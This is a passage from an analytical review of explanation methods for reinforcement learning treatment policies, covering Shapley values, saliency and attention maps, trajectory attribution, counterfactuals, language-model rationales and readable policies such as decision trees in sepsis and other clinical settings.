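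The policy recommends a vasopressor because it scores higher than fluids, but the 30 and the 20 are calculated from the vasopressor's score alone. A doctor who saw them would probably still conclude that the policy recommends a vasopressor mainly because of the blood pressure. Suppose fluids score 10 with neither measurement, 40 with blood pressure, 15 with lactate and 55 with both. The same calculation gives blood pressure 35 and lactate 10. The fourth condition allows us to subtract one treatment's values from the other's.

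| Score | Blood pressure | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fluids | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Vasopressor minus fluids | −5 | +10 | +5 |

Blood pressure counts in favour of fluids, and the policy chooses the vasopressor because of lactate. The first row is correct, but a doctor who saw only that row would misunderstand why the policy made that choice.

Developers can fix this by attributing the difference in score between the two best actions, but the doctor still would not learn what should happen after the dose. Someone at the bedside could check whether the blood pressure reaches 65 within the hour, but an attribution of +10 to lactate doesn't predict that. If the policy comes from conservative Q-learning, each score also partly reflects how often doctors chose the treatment, and the attribution divides both this part and the expected benefit among the inputs.

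### Hiding a measurement

To calculate v(C), the program has to hide measurements from a policy that requires all of them as input. One way is to replace the hidden values with those of randomly chosen patients. This can produce impossible patients, such as one whose mean blood pressure is higher than their systolic pressure, and the policy's response to such a patient means little.

The other common way is to average the policy's output over real patients who share the known values. The combinations are then realistic, but a measurement can get credit even if the policy doesn't use it. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a function that returns its first input and never uses its second. If the two inputs are correlated, the second still gets a share of the credit, because knowing it helps to guess the first. Lactate might get 20 points from a policy that never uses it, because patients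 with high lactate tend to have low blood pressure. Those points fairly describe what an observer can infer about the score from lactate, but they don't faithfully explain the output, which would stay the same if only the lactate value changed.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the averaging method, and average over the states that the policy itself would lead to. A hospital's charts record the states that patients passed through under their doctors' care. To use the method on a policy that nobody has used, the hospital would have to assume that the two sets of states are similar enough.

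The number of groups also doubles with each added measurement. Beechey and colleagues describe a small version of the game Minesweeper, with 16 squares and therefore 65,536 groups, as close to the limit for exact calculation. The AI Clinician's 48 variables would give about 281 trillion groups. Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one attempt to do this for sequential decisions. A doctor would then see an estimate that contains sampling error.

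### Explaining the action, the prediction or the outcome

A diagnostic model has one output to explain, whereas an explanation of a policy can attribute the action it chose, the return it predicted (such as a Q-value), or the return that actually follows. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs to show that these three attributions can differ. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, then left at a second sign, and arrives. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as quick.

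| What the attribution explains at the first junction | Direction on the sign | Distance on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| The predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The actual return | 0 | 0 |

The sign made the car turn right, so both parts of the sign get credit for the action. The sign appears only when the car is far from its destination, so it lowers the predicted return. It doesn't affect the actual return, because the return would have been the same whichever way the car turned.

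Beechey and colleagues examined a noughts and crosses position in which the program had to block the opponent from completing a line. With best play on both sides, every position the program reaches ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit for it. When they attributed the actual return instead, the opponent's two marks got the most credit, because the program would have lost without information about them. A person who saw only the first attribution would not learn that the opponent's marks mattered. Beechey and colleagues note that several earlier studies applied standard Shapley software to predicted values, and say it is a mistake to read the results as reasons for the behaviour.

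For a treatment policy, the attribution of the actual return would be the most interesting of the three. It would show how much patients' outcomes improve because the policy has access to their lactate measurements. Calculating it requires knowing what would happen to patients if the policy acted without those measurements. Beechey and colleagues could find this out by solving or simulating their games, but a hospital would have to estimate it with off-policy evaluation. The explanation would then be no more reliable than the estimates the hospital wanted to check.

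These attributions divide the chosen quantity correctly by definition, but people's interpretations of them need testing. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal the program's internal reasoning. In their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), they accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a simulated taxi game, then published an interpretation of the swapped numbers. If the people who invented the method can make sense of incorrect attributions, a doctor could probably make the same mistake.

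### Testing the story in video games

Researchers can test an explanation of a game-playing program by changing the game and watching what the program does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the program's output. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of a program's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with any further experiment. None of the nine claims that used attention maps was among those three.

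They then tested three claims on programs trained to play two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a popular claim is that programs learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the program had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead it grew fainter when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

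In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed number from time to time, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. The program played worse, by different amounts, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in highlighting and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The program depended on the number, but the map did not show which changes to it would hurt performance.

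The third claim was that the program tracks nearby enemies. Watching the maps had given the researchers the impression that enemies lit up as they came closer. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

The study by Atrey and colleagues is now dated and covers one learning algorithm and two games, so it doesn't show that newer attributions fail in the same way. But the procedure they recommend is still a good one, which is to turn each explanation into a prediction that could prove false. If someone claims that a sepsis policy gives a vasopressor because of high lactate, the dose should fall when lactate is lowered in the chart and related measurements are changed as they would change in a real patient. A developer could test this on a thousand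 charts without putting anyone at risk, because the test only requires running the policy. A pass would mean that the claim about the policy is right, and a doctor could then argue about whether lactate is a good reason to give the drug.

### Attention weights in a sepsis system

Many neural networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each input and passes on the heavily weighted inputs more strongly. Using these weights as an explanation takes no extra computation, but they can mislead because later layers can cancel a strong signal or amplify a weak one. Suppose blood pressure gets a weight of 0.7 and lactate 0.1. If the later layers let blood pressure raise the scores of fluids and vasopressors equally, blood pressure doesn't affect the choice between them, and lactate may decide it. A weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a measurement counted for or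 against the treatment.

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) offers attention as one of several sources of interpretability. The system uses 27,799 intensive care stays from the Boston data and the American multi-hospital database. It uses 30 variables to describe a patient and chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. The attention layer comes before the part of the network that scores the actions, so a patient's attention weights are the same whichever treatment the system chooses. The weights therefore can't explain why the system chose a vasopressor over fluids.

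A more basic difficulty is that the final recommendation comes from three models, and the paper displays the attention of only one, the reinforcement learning agent. The other two are trained classifiers. If either predicts with enough confidence that a patient should get fluids or a vasopressor, its prediction overrides the agent's choice.

This probably happens often with fluids. The agent alone identified 15% of the cases in which fluids were the correct answer, and the combined system identified 60%, so at least three-quarters of the system's correct fluid recommendations must have come from the other models. For those patients, a doctor looking at the attention plot would be looking at a model that did not produce the recommendation.

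The second source of interpretability is clustering. The team sorted patients into 124 groups and labelled each group low, intermediate or high risk by how many of its patients died within 48 hours. New intensive care patients get the label of the group they resemble. The label may help a doctor decide whom to see first, but it doesn't give a reason for a treatment. The labels also need checking, because the paper's table lists groups 97 and 108 both among the high-risk groups, where every patient died, and among the low-risk groups, where at most 4.2% did.

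Kumar and colleagues show the attention weights for one patient. Blood pressure has the largest weight, which is plausible because any doctor would look at it first. The paper reports no test of whether the recommendations changed when the heavily weighted measurements did, so it has no evidence that the weights are faithful to the policy.

### Similar patients and influential records

Doctors are used to reasoning from earlier patients and may find them easier to judge than weights. The simplest way to explain a recommendation using earlier patients is to search the records for ones similar to the current patient and show their treatments and outcomes. This explanation is faithful for a policy like the one Gottesman and colleagues evaluated, which copies the usual treatment of the 50 most similar patients. For a neural network, the patients come from a separate search, so they may have had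 little to do with the network's output. Hidden confounding could also make their outcomes misleading.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, instead look for the records that made the policy what it is. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one record. Their method works as follows:

1. A network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories.
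2. The program retrains the policy once for each group, leaving that group out and keeping all other settings the same.
3. For the decision in question, it finds the retrained policies whose action differs most from the original one.
4. If several are tied, it picks the one whose removal changed the data least, and credits the decision to that group.
5. It displays the three trajectories in the group that best match the current situation.

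In an earlier example, four patients who happened to survive on a rare dose changed a recommendation from a vasopressor to fluids. An attribution to blood pressure and lactate would not reveal this. Retraining without the four patients would, because the recommendation would switch back, so the method could be valuable to an auditor. In practice, though, the program removes whole groups, and the four might be in a group of several hundred. It would then display the three patients most similar to the current one, who might not include any of the four.

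Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a small grid maze, the submarine game Seaquest and a simulated running robot. In the maze, they divided 60 trajectories into ten groups, and leaving out a group changed the action in 2% to 14% of the positions. As one would hope, most of the credit went to a few groups with information about reaching the goal or avoiding lava.

The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. Leaving out any one of the eight groups of trajectories produced a retrained policy that chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of cases. Seaquest has 18 actions, so a policy that chose at random would differ about 94% of the time. If removing any group changes nearly every decision, training may be unstable, as Lu and colleagues found with different seeds, and the changes can't be attributed to what was in the group. A useful control would be to leave out the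 same number of trajectories at random and see how many decisions change.

The paper also states that the original policy's estimated value was at least as high as those of the retrained policies, as expected if every group taught it something useful. But in Seaquest, two of the eight retrained policies had higher estimates (87.3 and 89.2, against 86.0 for the original). The two groups left out of their training were the ones credited with the most decisions, 57% of the total between them.

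Ten people who knew the maze well then chose the trajectory that best explained a move, from a set containing the method's trajectories, a random trajectory and one from another group. They picked one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time. In a second task, nine of the ten considered one of the method's trajectories relevant, but they rated another no better than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% in the first task as people failing to identify what influenced the program, which assumes the method was right. The study measured plausibility, meaning whether the explanations matched people's expectations. The only evidence of faithfulness is the retraining.

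Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce these results and could only partly confirm the main claims. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a long trajectory often contains several different behaviours, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments instead. For a patient who spent three days in intensive care, a shorter segment would at least direct the doctor to the relevant hours. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) adds that the groups themselves can be hard to interpret. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory explanations to policies with several objectives, but the published tests described here come from games and simulated robots, where a wrong explanation harms no one.

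### Changing the patient to change the advice

To produce the simplest counterfactual explanation, a program changes one measurement and runs the policy again. If the policy recommends a vasopressor for a patient with a lactate of 4, the program might find that the policy would have recommended fluids if the lactate were below 3. This is the easiest explanation in this section to test for faithfulness, because anyone with access to the policy can enter the lower value and check the result in seconds.

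It can also help the doctor decide what to do next. If the advice would change at a lactate of 3 and the patient's value of 4 was measured six hours ago, the doctor has a good reason to repeat the test before acting.

But the statement describes only the policy, and doesn't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would make fluids the better treatment. The same recommendation usually has many counterfactuals, since a higher blood pressure or a lower heart rate might also have changed it, and the program has to select which to display. Changing lactate alone may also produce a combination of values that no patient could have. If the network takes the patient's history as input, someone has to decide whether to change only the latest value, which creates a sudden drop, or the earlier ones too.

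### Changing the treatment to change the outcome

After a patient dies, doctors often review the case and ask whether a different decision would have saved the patient. This question is also counterfactual, but it is about the patient, not the policy. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) proposes a way to search for the sequence of treatments that would have given a particular patient the best outcome.

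The method needs a structural causal model, which calculates the next state from the current state, the action and a term for everything else, which we can call luck. In the models that they use, one can work backwards from what happened to find the patient's luck, then replay the case with the same luck and different treatments. Suppose the model for blood pressure is

next pressure = current pressure + 10 · drug + luck

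where drug is 1 if the patient got a vasopressor and 0 if not. A patient's pressure fell from 55 to 50 without the drug, so their luck was −5. With the drug, it would have been 55 + 10 − 5 = 60, still below the target of 65.

Now suppose that the same bad luck that makes a patient do worse than average without the drug makes them do better than average with it. The replay then gives 55 + 10 + 5 = 70, and the drug would have worked. If good and bad luck are equally common and equally large, the two models predict the same range of pressures as each other, both for treated patients and for untreated ones. No amount of data of this kind, even from a randomised trial, could show which model is right. A researcher has to choose between them by assuming something, for example that patients who do badly without the drug also do badly with it.

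Finding the best sequence is difficult even when the model is right. With 25 actions and 18 decisions, there are about 10²⁵ sequences. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that we can't expect an efficient method that works in every case. Their search explores the most promising sequences first, and is guaranteed to find the best one according to the model if similar states lead to similar next states. The search could help a team choose which hours of a difficult case to discuss, but it can't establish that the patient would have lived.

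### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn a recommendation into the kind of sentence that doctors write themselves. In the sepsis system by Kumar and colleagues, a program takes the patient's state and the recommended treatment, searches a collection of expert texts on sepsis for relevant passages, and gives everything to a language model. One of the resulting rationales reads: "Vasopressor therapy was initiated due to persistent hypotension (MAP < 65 mmHg) and elevated lactate". (MAP is mean arterial pressure.)

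This has much of what a doctor wants from a reason, including a finding that a nurse can measure again. But by the paper's description, the language model receives only the patient's information and the chosen treatment, not the scores of the four treatments, the attention weights, or which of the three models made the choice. It then writes why somemight give that treatment to that patient. If the system had picked the vasopressor at random, the language model could have written the same sentence from the same information. The paper describes its two sample rationales as clinically sound, but reports no ratings by doctors and no test of faithfulness.

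*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* makes more careful claims about its rationales, stating that they don't reconstruct the computation behind each treatment choice. One language model proposes eight pairs of doses that doctors might plausibly give, and a separate network picks the pair with the highest estimated value, excluding those for which its own estimates differ too much. A second language model then writes a rationale from the chosen doses and up to four recent sets of measurements, without seeing the estimated values. The developers separated the two steps so that a persuasive explanation couldn't influence the treatment. They trained the second model on explanations that another model had written for doctors' past decisions, so its training examples were also guesses about the reasons for a decision.

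The rationales were tested on 1,000 decisions from 500 patients. A rationale counted as mentioning shock, for instance, only if it also cited an abnormal value of a relevant measurement. Mentions of shock became more common as lactate rose, mentions of kidney trouble as creatinine rose, and mentions of breathing problems as fluid balance rose. Problems with blood clotting came up too rarely to assess. The rationales therefore follow the patient's actual measurements, which rules out one serious kind of failure, describing a different patient. But the test only checks whether the text fits the chart, and the model that wrote the rationales passed it without any information about how the policy works.

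Researchers could come closer to measuring faithfulness with a simple test. They would give the rationale model the same patient twice, once with the recommended doses and once with doses the policy ranked much lower, and ask doctors to guess from the rationales which doses the policy recommended. If both rationales are equally convincing, a doctor can't use them to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

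The measurements displayed next to the rationale may be more useful than the rationale itself. In the developers' mock-up, the system recommends the highest fluid level for a patient with stable blood pressure and normal lactate who has already had a lot of fluid. The imagined reviewer notices that the dose doesn't fit the patient's condition and reduces it to the lowest level above zero. The reviewer needed only the chart and the recommended dose to do this.

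## Policies restricted to a form that experts can read

An explanation added to a finished policy may not match what the policy does. A readable policy avoids this problem because the rule that a doctor reads, for example, is the same rule that produces the dose. Developers can approximate a trained network with a simpler, readable policy, or learn a readable policy directly.

### Rudin's case for readable models

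*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using readable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. When a model is used to treat patients, an explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

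A model that closely imitates another model's predictions can still rely on different inputs. Most models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions and still be wrong about how the model made them.

This argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, such as "had lactate been below 3, the advice would have been fluids", because they can be exactly true of a policy. Rudin's main objection to counterfactuals is that people often have to weigh facts outside the database. A doctor who notices mottled knees needs to know how much the policy's advice already accounts for poor circulation, and a counterfactual shows only one change that would flip the advice.

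Rudin argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones when the inputs are meaningful variables, as most in a patient's chart are, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. Short rules also leave less room for typing errors because they require fewer entries. If 1% of entries are wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

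Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models to be common. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

Many policies do seem to fit the sepsis charts. When Lu and colleagues trained the same network five times, the policies had similar estimated values but gave different advice on vasopressors. However, Rudin's examples are mostly predictions, whose accuracy is much easier to measure than a policy's value. Two policies with the same estimated value could lead to very different numbers of deaths. A hospital that picks a readable policy might therefore give up a real benefit, even though no one can demonstrate that benefit from the charts.

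The same difficulty affects Rudin's proposed rules. One would bar organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Applying this rule to treatment policies would require a reliable way to compare their performance, which hospitals lack. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how well readable models perform. That would be workable for treatment policies, and would at least force developers to try a readable model.

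### Copying a network into a tree

VIPER is a well-known method for turning a trained network into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Let the network control the system and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose.
3. Draw a sample of these states, favouring those where a mistake would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
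4. Let the tree control the system, add the states it reaches to the data, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Each state is weighted by how much a mistake there could lose, measured as the gap between the network's value for the state and its Q-value for the worst action. A state whose best action scores 90 and worst scores 10 has a weight of 80, while a state with scores of 62 and 50 has a weight of 12. The tree therefore has more branches for states where the choice of action matters most.

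This weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree played perfectly with 769 nodes, while an older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
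|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. Using an automated checker on a simplified version of Pong, they found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge, because the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it. They added one branch at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the flaw. A copied tree is a new policy, so a hospital would have to audit it even if it had already approved the network.

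VIPER also can't run on charts alone, because step 4 puts the unfinished tree in control. A developer could stop after fitting a tree to the states in the charts, but patients reached those states under their doctors' care. The tree's own doses might lead patients into states where nobody had compared it with the network. VIPER's weights may also be unreliable, because they depend on the Q-value of the worst action, which in a hospital may be a dose that doctors never gave, making its Q-value little more than a guess. Even a tree that copied the network perfectly would reproduce every error the network had learned from the charts.

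### Searching for short formulas

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) learned readable policies directly, with gas and wind turbines in mind. Engineers at such plants are in a similar position to hospitals, because they have years of operating records but can't let a program experiment with the machinery.

The policy is a short formula that turns the state into an action. A neural network first learns from the records how the system responds to actions. The program then generates up to 1,000 random formulas, runs each one in this learned model, and scores it by the total reward. It combines parts of the better formulas, adjusts their constants, adds new random formulas, and repeats. At the end, it returns the best formula found at each level of complexity.

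Complexity is a weighted count of a formula's parts. A variable, a constant, an addition or a multiplication counts as 1, a division as 2, and an if-then condition as 5. The formula 0.5 · pressure + speed therefore has a complexity of 5. Engineers can change these weights before training if they find some parts harder to read than others. After training, they can choose how much performance to give up for a shorter formula.

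Hein and colleagues tested the method on two classic control problems and a benchmark designed to resemble industrial plants. Formulas found by searching directly for high reward performed better than formulas fitted to imitate a good neural network policy. A likely reason is that a short formula can't imitate everything the network does, while a direct search optimizes reward within the same length.

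An engineer can read the formula and see how it would respond to a rise in pressure. But the evidence that the formula is good comes from the learned model, which is itself a neural network. If hidden confounding in a hospital's charts led such a model to predict that vasopressors kill, the search would find a short, clear formula for withholding the drugs.

### Choosing what most doctors chose

Matsson and colleagues train a decision tree to predict what doctors did, rather than to learn which treatment is best. This is an ordinary prediction task with a known answer for every case. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree contains patients whom doctors treated in similar ways. The policy either gives every patient in a leaf the most common treatment there or restricts the choice to the two or three most common.

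Suppose doctors gave fluids to half the patients in one leaf:

| Treatment | Doctors | Most common only | Two most common | Three most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 50% | 100% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| Vasopressor | 30% | 0% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Both | 15% | 0% | 0% | 15.8% |
| Neither | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy allows two or three treatments, the doctor chooses among them and can use the percentages as a guide. Allowing more treatments also makes the policy easier to evaluate. For this single decision, a patient who received fluids has an importance weight of 2 if the policy always gives fluids, but 1.25 if it allows two treatments.

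The team tried this on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, and on sepsis. The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients in an American registry and eight types of treatment, with decisions usually months apart. Most patients stayed on their previous drug, which filled a single tree with repeated branches. The team therefore used separate trees for the first treatment, for whether a patient would switch, and for what they would switch to. A rheumatologist can recognise the patterns in these trees. For example, among patients with more active disease, doctors were more likely to change the treatment of those on older drugs or none.

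The trees predicted the doctors' choices about as accurately as a neural network that used the full history. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis and 86.8 for sepsis, while the network scored 91.8 and 88.1. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, reports that readable models using the latest measurements and a few simple summaries of the past also did about as well as opaque ones across four clinical tasks. These results support Rudin's argument about prediction, but they don't show what doctors should do.

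The team then evaluated the policies with weighted importance sampling on 50 random splits of the data. For arthritis, the value is 10 minus the disease activity score, averaged over visits. For sepsis, it is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The sepsis data cover only the first 24 hours, or about six decisions.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample size | Sepsis value | Effective sample size |
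|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual care | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Two most common | 0.0 | 566.1 | 74.6 | 277.7 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639.2 | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

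In arthritis, a policy of always giving the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, while four reinforcement learning policies had between 3.0 and 7.3. Estimated disease activity under the most common treatment was 1.8 points lower than under actual care, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. The data can at least support this comparison with actual care, provided that no hidden factor distorts it.

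In sepsis, the policy's effective sample size was 64, against 1.7 to 19.3 for the reinforcement learning policies. Though much higher, this is only 3% of the test patients, well below the 10% threshold in Rhee's checklist. The estimated gain corresponds to a rise in survival from 85.8% to 87.1%. In the middle half of the 50 splits, the policy's value ranged from 66.8 to 82.9, and the doctors' value of 71.6 is well within that range. The policies that allow two or three treatments exceed the 10% threshold, but they leave more of the decision to the doctor.

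Random treatment had the highest estimated value in sepsis. Its score of 97.9 would mean that 99% of patients survive when a program picks their doses at random. The effective sample size was only 1.6, so one or two survivors could have produced this absurd result. A deep Q-learning policy scored 89.3, with an effective sample size of 1.7. The paper calls its figures averages, but a quarter of the random policy's scores were 59.7 or lower, so 97.9 cannot be their mean and is probably their median.

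Even the better-supported gains may not be real. When a policy avoids unusual treatments, its estimated survival rate gives no weight to patients who received them. If doctors mostly gave those treatments to patients who were already dying, and the tree's variables don't fully capture how ill they were, leaving those patients out raises the estimate without improving actual survival.

Following the majority could improve care if doctors differ because of habit or error, but it could do harm if they differ because they have information that the tree doesn't use. In the leaf above, the 30% who received a vasopressor may have been the patients who looked grey and confused, and the first version of the policy would give them fluids like everyone else.

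The policy also can't identify a rarely used treatment as the best one. If doctors almost never start vasopressors early in a group of patients who would benefit, the tree will still recommend the usual treatment for them. The team's outcome-based version has slightly more room to find better treatments, because it chooses whichever of the two or three most common treatments had the best recorded outcomes. Its estimated values are higher, but its effective sample sizes fall to between 7 and 19, and Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden confounding could inflate the estimates.

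In return, the doctor gets a simple reason, which is that most doctors chose this treatment for patients with these findings. Unlike a score from conservative Q-learning, this is clearly a claim about usual practice, and the doctor can judge it as one.

### Giving advice on only a few decisions

A policy is also easier to inspect if it gives advice only where doctors disagree. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to treating dangerously low blood pressure, using 15,653 intensive care stays from the Boston database. The policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor, and fluids with a vasopressor.

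The program first learns which patients count as similar by predicting their doctors' choices. It then looks for hours when a patient's blood pressure was low and similar patients had received different treatments, each at least 20 times. It groups these hours into "decision regions" and learns which of the commonly used treatments to recommend in each. Outside these regions, the policy follows usual practice. This method reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions, so the whole policy fits in one small chart.

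The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for the doctors' own practice. The team trained three versions with different rewards, based on blood pressure, the risk of death and actual survival, and their recommendations were largely similar. Zhang and colleagues treat the favourable estimates only as grounds for a careful inspection by doctors, which turned up both sensible and doubtful advice:

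| Region | Patients | What doctors did | What the policy recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slightly low pressure, other measurements reassuring | Usually gave a vasopressor, with or without fluids | No treatment, in two of the three versions |
| 6 and 7 | Already on high vasopressor doses | Gave a vasopressor, with or without fluids | Both |
| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressures, high lactate | Disagreed | No treatment, in two of the three versions |

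The advice for region 2 is plausible, because the doctors may have been reacting to a single number. The patients in region 6 had also received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so their doctors may have feared that more fluid would collect in the lungs. The policy apparently gives this danger less weight than the doctors did.

The advice for regions 17 and 18 resembles that of the earlier sepsis policies that withheld high doses from the sickest patients. The team suggests that these patients may have been so ill that no treatment made much difference in the records. That might be true, but hidden confounding could also produce this advice. With only 19 rows to read, a doctor will notice the advice before anyone acts on it, but will need other evidence to find out whether it is right. The team read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy and found plans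 such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for specific treatments.

Inspection also improved the policy. Doctors who reviewed earlier versions suggested more variables and asked the team to focus on pressures below 65, and the policy's estimated advantage over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37. The team hopes that, after further testing, doctors could follow its advice from a printed guideline, without a computer.

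In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) restrict advice differently, using a method called PROP-RL that leaves the decision to the doctor wherever the choice seems to make little difference to survival. They applied it to loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove salt and water and can relieve fluid in the lungs. The data covered 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen, and the policy decided once a day whether to give the drug.

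The policy sorts patients into 60 groups. In 36 it defers to the doctor, and in 22 it recommends what most doctors did. In the remaining two, it always recommends the drug, although doctors gave it only about a third of the time. For patients who were ever in either of these two groups, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.8), with an effective sample size of 550 out of 2,152. For all test patients, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with an effective sample size of 3,168 out of 6,805.

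Deferring to doctors made the evaluation possible. When the team removed deferral, no policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data. Deferral also lets a reviewer concentrate on two groups instead of thousands of separate disagreements.

Patients in those two groups were older than average and had slightly worse kidney function, which might explain why doctors held back. The team argues, however, that high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, show that these patients had too much fluid and could still benefit. BNP averaged 540 in one group and 405 in the other, compared with 397 overall, so the argument fits the first group much better than the second. A reviewer could discover this in minutes because there were only two groups to check.

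### When a readable policy is still hard to understand

How much of a tree someone has to read depends on their job. VIPER's tree for balancing a pole has one question, while the 769-node tree for Pong has 384 questions and 385 leaves. A doctor who wanted to know why a tree that size recommended a dose would follow a single path, but an auditor would have to consider all 385 leaves and how they fit together. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a computer can always list the rules behind a deep tree's decision, but people can't work through such a tree themselves.

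Small decision trees may perform badly. In the bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Delft University of Technology), Polenciuc (2025) trained trees on nine datasets recorded from simulated robots and compared them with an ensemble of 1,000 trees, which nobody could read as a whole.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One tree, up to 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
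| One tree, up to 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| One tree, up to 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| One tree, up to 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| 1,000 trees combined | 76.8 |

The trees that a person could reasonably check reached only 10–14% of the combined trees' score. Small trees may do better in medicine, because a treatment policy often chooses from a short list, while a robot needs finely graded movements in several joints at once. Matsson's results on predicting doctors' choices also suggest this. But nobody can run a small and a large sepsis tree on the same patients to measure how much worse the small one performs.

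A short policy can also be unreadable because of its inputs. A doctor can understand a rule about lactate, but not an equally short rule about one of the 128 numbers from Sun and Tang's network. PROP-RL has this problem because a neural network condenses 243 features before the program forms the 60 groups. The team aimed for a robust policy and doesn't present it as readable. A reviewer can look up the average patient in a group, but a doctor can't tell from the chart which group a patient belongs to.

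The 19 regions for low blood pressure have a milder version of the problem. Their average measurements are familiar, but a learned measure of similarity and a clustering algorithm determine which patients belong to each region. A printed guideline would need simpler entry rules, which would put some patients in different regions. The team would then have to evaluate the policy again.

An input may also have nothing to do with the patient's condition. The Delft policies take as inputs the robot's state, the time, and the total reward the user asks for. In training, the policies learn which actions came before high or low rewards, so a user who wants good performance requests a high reward. As the robot earns reward, the program subtracts it from the requested total.

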